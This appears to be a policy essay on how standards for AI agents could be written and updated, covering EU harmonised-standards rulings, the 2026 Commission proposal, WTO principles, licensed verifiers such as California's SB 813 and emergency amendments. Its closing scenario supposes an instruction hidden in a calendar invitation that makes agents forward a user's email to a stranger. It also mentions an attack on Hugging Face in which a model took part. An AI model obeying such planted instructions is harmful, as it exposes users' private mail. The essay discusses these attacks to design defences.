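The builder James Elliott Construction laid crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, particularly on sulphur. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court whether it could interpret that standard, since CEN, a private body, had written it.

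The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, because the standard's requirements determine whether a product gets the presumption of conformity.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that it concerns only the court's power to answer such questions from national courts. On a broader reading, the Commission must take responsibility for each cited text much as it does for its own rules. The Commission would then have good reason to check every revision closely, even when a committee has worked quickly.

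The second ruling supports the broader reading. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the court ruled for the non-profits. In *Is it really all about the money?*, Kanevskaia summarises the result as a rule that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should be free to read. Free access helps small companies and outside critics, but it threatens the income standards bodies earn from sales.

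In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards to address both problems. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would create free repositories of standards, allow more use of specifications from outside the official bodies, and let interim documents support conformity until the full standard is finished. It would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback when suitable harmonised standards are missing. The Commission estimates that the average time to develop a standard would fall from six years to four.

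Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and wrote that the existing system had adapted little to fast-moving technologies such as software. But the shorter average of four years is still more than twice as long as MCP took to reach its fifth version, so the interim documents may matter more for agents. The Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warned in *Common Specifications* that nobody had settled who holds the copyright in common specifications, and that adopting them before the wider reform could cause fragmentation.

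### Trade rules and poorer countries

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member governments to base technical rules for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2000, the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for writing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries.

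The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to an agent that a company sells as an online service, but the principles are still a reasonable test of whether other countries should accept a standard. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges applied the principle of openness when they found that a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was not an international standard, because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. An agent standard from a few invited companies would be open to the same objection.

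One of the principles, effectiveness and relevance, requires standards bodies to respond to new technology and to review obsolete texts. Under the agreement's code of practice, these bodies should allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, but may allow less when an urgent safety problem arises.

Sixty days may be too short for a national body with two or three staff and no AI specialist to prepare comments. Its country can have a formal right to comment but no influence on the text. Money for experts and translation would help, and so would a right to reopen a rushed decision.

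### Five ways to divide the work

The designs below divide the work differently between governments, experts and companies. A government could combine several of them.

| Design | Who decides | Who gets a hearing | Why companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable duties in law, with separate technical documents | Legislators set the duty, and experts or an agency write the documents | Voters' representatives on the duty, and participants in the drafting on the details | Fines or lawsuits for breaching the duty |
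| Versions that expire | A standards body renews or replaces each version | Organisations that can take part in every cycle | A law or contract requires the current version |
| Code-first, with later formal adoption | A project's maintainers write the text, then national bodies accept or reject it | Mostly the programmers who use it | Products need to connect, and buyers may cite the formal edition |
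| Licensed private verifiers | Government sets the goals, and each verifier chooses its methods | Mostly the verifier's clients, unless the licence requires more | They need a verifier's approval, or want the evidence it gives |
| Emergency amendments | A small standing group | Members first, everyone else afterwards | A law gives the amendment force |

#### Stable duties with separate documents

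EU product laws already work this way, and *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* calls the method an effective way to remove technical barriers to trade. A law might require developers to protect users against known ways of misdirecting an agent, while separate documents would list the attacks, defences and tests. The duty would cover a new attack without amendment, and the documents could change every few months.

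A duty this general leaves whoever writes the documents to decide how often an agent may fall for an attack. An agent that does so once in 100 attempts is much more dangerous than one that does so once in 10,000, so choosing a limit means deciding how much risk the public should bear. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, argues that standards should follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking them against EU law. On that view, legislators or an accountable agency should choose the acceptable failure rate, and technical experts should choose how to measure it.

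Small companies also struggle more with a vague duty, because they can't employ lawyers to interpret it. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, supports the proposal's aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms. ANEC wants timely standards too, as long as faster procedures do not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

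The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules also showed that a stable legal duty helps only if legislators let it apply before the supporting standards are complete. They could perhaps set lower penalties for companies that have made a reasonable effort.

#### Versions that expire

Under an expiry rule, each version of a standard would lapse on a set date unless the responsible body renewed or replaced it. The IETF's drafts already lapse this way, but the closest example among finished standards is much slower. Outside specifications that ISO and IEC have adopted go to a new ballot every five years (Newberry, 2023, *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*).

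Expiry would stop a committee from keeping an outdated standard through neglect. But if nothing replaced the expired version, a developer whose agent was likely to fail the next version would gain by blocking agreement on it. The standards body could reverse that incentive with a default that developers dislike, such as requiring a person's approval for every payment an agent makes until a new version takes effect.

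Frequent new versions also cost money in staff time. Suppose a company needs two people for two weeks to check its agent against each new version, and versions come out twice a year. A company with thousands of staff would hardly notice those eight weeks of work, but they would take up more than 3% of total working time in a firm of five. Charities and consumer groups face a similar burden if they want to comment on every version, so frequent revision could leave the large developers as the only regular participants.

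The body could limit these costs by giving each part of a standard its own lifetime. A list of known attacks might expire after six months, while a requirement to keep a log of the agent's actions might last five years. Companies would then have to check only the part that had changed.

#### Code first, formal adoption later

A code-first project can seek formal standing once its specification has worked in practice. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, has a fast route called the publicly available specification (PAS) process. An outside text that passes this process becomes a full International Standard, unlike the temporary ISO documents that are also called PAS.

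Only approved organisations can submit a specification, and there were 15 of them in 2023. One of them is the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, where Newberry was a standards consultant. He put the process at six to nine months, compared with 24 to 36 for a standard written inside ISO. The submitter keeps control of the specification and writes later revisions.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing a piece of software's components and their licences, went through this process in 369 days. The foundation submitted it on 20 August 2020 (SPDX, 2020), and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V2.2.1* (2021) lists it as published on 24 August 2021. According to ISO/IEC, the ballot ran from 8 December to 2 March, so 110 days passed before voting, 84 during it and 175 after it. The whole process was slower than Newberry's estimate but still much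 faster than the usual one.

Keeping the ISO edition up to date proved harder. The project went on to publish versions 2.2.2, 2.3 and 3.0, according to a list from SPDX, but the ISO edition remained at 2.2.1. Version 3.0 came out in April 2024, and its ISO ballot started 23 months later, on 16 March 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026). In June 2026, the content of the current ISO edition was almost six years old, compared with just over two years for the project's latest version.

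Version 3.0 can describe AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software, so a government that cites the 2021 edition when buying AI products asks for a format that lacks those additions. Price can also limit access. ISO/IEC charged 135 Swiss francs for the draft of version 3.0, although the project publishes its specification for free.

The fast route saves time partly because national bodies join after the main decisions are made. OASIS, another approved submitter, explained this to the group behind its format for security advisories. The formal ballot would go to all of JTC 1 instead of its cybersecurity experts, and OASIS would not accept substantive technical changes because its members had already approved the work. A country that joins at the ballot can therefore vote no but can't negotiate changes of substance. OASIS planned to show the cybersecurity experts an early draft report,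 which is sensible but gives them no power over the text.

This safeguard against capture is weak if one company's engineers dominate the original project. If a message format doesn't work, other developers can at least demonstrate that. A behavioural standard would need users, civil society and poorer countries to take part before the project finalised the text.

A formal edition of MCP would also soon be out of date. Even if new versions came only every 245 days, the longest gap so far, at least one would appear during a 369-day adoption. Formal adoption would suit the parts of MCP that rarely change better than it would suit the login rules.

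#### Private verifiers with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and licenses several private regulators. Each company buys regulation from one of them. The regulators turn the government's goals into technical requirements, which they can change without a new law.

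Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of friendly standards bodies. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that a regulator keep its licence only if it can show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government sets. Regulators could then compete on cost or convenience, but not by offering less safety.

The argument depends on whether the government can measure the outcomes. It can count road accidents fairly well, but if a serious agent failure happens once in a million tasks, a careless regulator could have a clean record for years. Credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the issuers they rated, gave high ratings to mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, and the outcomes became visible only after the damage was done.

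*Both eyes open* (2023) used game theory to study how the government should pay private regulators. In the model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly because companies adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators look, and regulators lose their reason to invest in better methods. The paper instead recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found. This still requires someone else to discover what they missed.

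California adopted part of the idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must revise its criteria as technology changes.

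Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy regulation, but California's law does not require any developer to use a verifier. The main incentive to use one is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), an earlier version offered certified companies some protection from liability. The final law gives companies less reason to take part, but they remain answerable if an approved agent causes harm.

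A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that a separate California regime could add to fragmentation. Other states have gone less far. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, reported that a Virginia law directs a commission to study such verification and that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot.

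SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a verifier may still want repeat business. Even a non-profit can come to depend on the company it examines. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Funding verification through a levy on all developers, and having an agency assign the verifiers, would make verifiers less dependent on the companies they examine.

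#### A standing group for emergencies

A small group could have the power to amend a standard as soon as someone reports a dangerous new attack. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would let other standards organisations contribute technical work when a need is urgent, but it would not create such a group.

The US National Fire Protection Association has a closer model, the "tentative interim amendment", which it can issue to change a fire or electrical code between editions. Three-quarters of the technical committee must agree that the change is sound and urgent, and the public can comment before the association issues it. The amendment then becomes a proposal for the next edition, so the normal process can correct it.

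When US workers face a grave danger, the Labor Department can issue a legally binding emergency standard without consulting the public first, but it must follow with a permanent one within six months. Courts can still block an emergency standard, as the Supreme Court did in January 2022 with one that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19.

Many of the people who could understand a new attack involving agents within days work for the large developers. They would be useful on the panel, but they might prefer an amendment that their own products already satisfied. A panel could take evidence from developers but not let their employees vote. It could also publish its reasons and hold a hearing for outsiders soon after each decision.

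An amendment that describes an attack in detail also shows attackers how to carry it out, so the panel may have to warn developers privately and publish later. Outsiders would then have no chance to catch a mistake in time.

### A new attack reported on day 0

Suppose a researcher reports that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can make agents forward a user's email to a stranger. The dates below depend on these assumptions:

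- One team understands the attack well enough to publish guidance on day 14.
- A test is ready on day 45, after a second laboratory has repeated it.
- A full public consultation lasts 84 days, and answering the comments takes another 30.
- Officials need 94 days to update a legal reference, as they did for EN 18286.
- Nobody sues, and every vote succeeds.

A company has a binding duty once it could face a penalty, or lose an approval it needs, for leaving its agent open to the attack.

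| Design | Guidance | Test | Revised text | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable duty with separate documents | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 159 | Before day 0, in general terms |
| Versions that expire | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 105 to 285 | Day 195 to 375 |
| Code-first, with later formal adoption | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 113 from the project, day 482 from ISO and IEC | Day 576 |
| Licensed private verifiers | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 60 | Day 60 to 150 |
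| Emergency amendments | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 21 | Day 35 |

The revised document under a stable duty appears on day 159 (45 + 84 + 30). If it is a harmonised standard, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity 94 days later, on day 253.

For expiring versions, the example assumes a new version every 180 days, with the text frozen for the final 60. A fix ready just before the freeze comes out on day 105, and one that just misses it comes out on day 285. The old version remains valid for 90 more days, and the law requires whichever version is valid. With a fixed reference, the new version would also have to wait for officials to act.

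The code-first project takes 68 days to publish its fix, as MCP did between locking its latest version and releasing it. Formal adoption then takes 369 days, as it did for SPDX, and the new legal reference takes another 94. If a law treated the project's text as US law treats the toy standard, the text would become binding 180 days after publication, on day 293. That would save more than nine months and still let officials veto the text.

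The verifier rewrites its criteria in 15 days and tests each client once every 90 days. These deadlines are based on companies needing its approval, as in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Under SB 813, no developer has to use a verifier, so there would be no binding duty. A verifier might also keep its tests secret to gain an advantage over rivals, so a licence should require it to share tests for dangerous attacks.

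Guidance and tests arrive on the same days in every case because nobody needs legal authority to publish them, but they can still have legal effects. Under a general duty, a court would be unlikely to punish a developer for failing to stop an unknown attack on day 1. By day 60, a court could ask why the developer had ignored both the guidance and the test. Quick informal documents can therefore establish much of what a stable duty requires in practice before the formal text is ready.

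The emergency panel votes a week after the guidance and gives companies 14 days to comply, so companies must comply ten days before a reliable test exists. Without one, the panel would probably have to choose a crude rule that is easy to check, such as requiring agents to ignore every instruction in a calendar entry. An agent would then also ignore a user's own reminder to send a file before a meeting. An amendment requiring a person's approval before an agent forwards email to a new address would do less damage if the panel had misunderstood the attack.

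If the amendment lapses after 180 days, it ends on day 215, 38 days before the EU could give legal effect to a permanent replacement. The panel would need one extension. To prevent the panel from using extensions to avoid consultation, the law could allow an extension only after a permanent draft has gone out for public comment.
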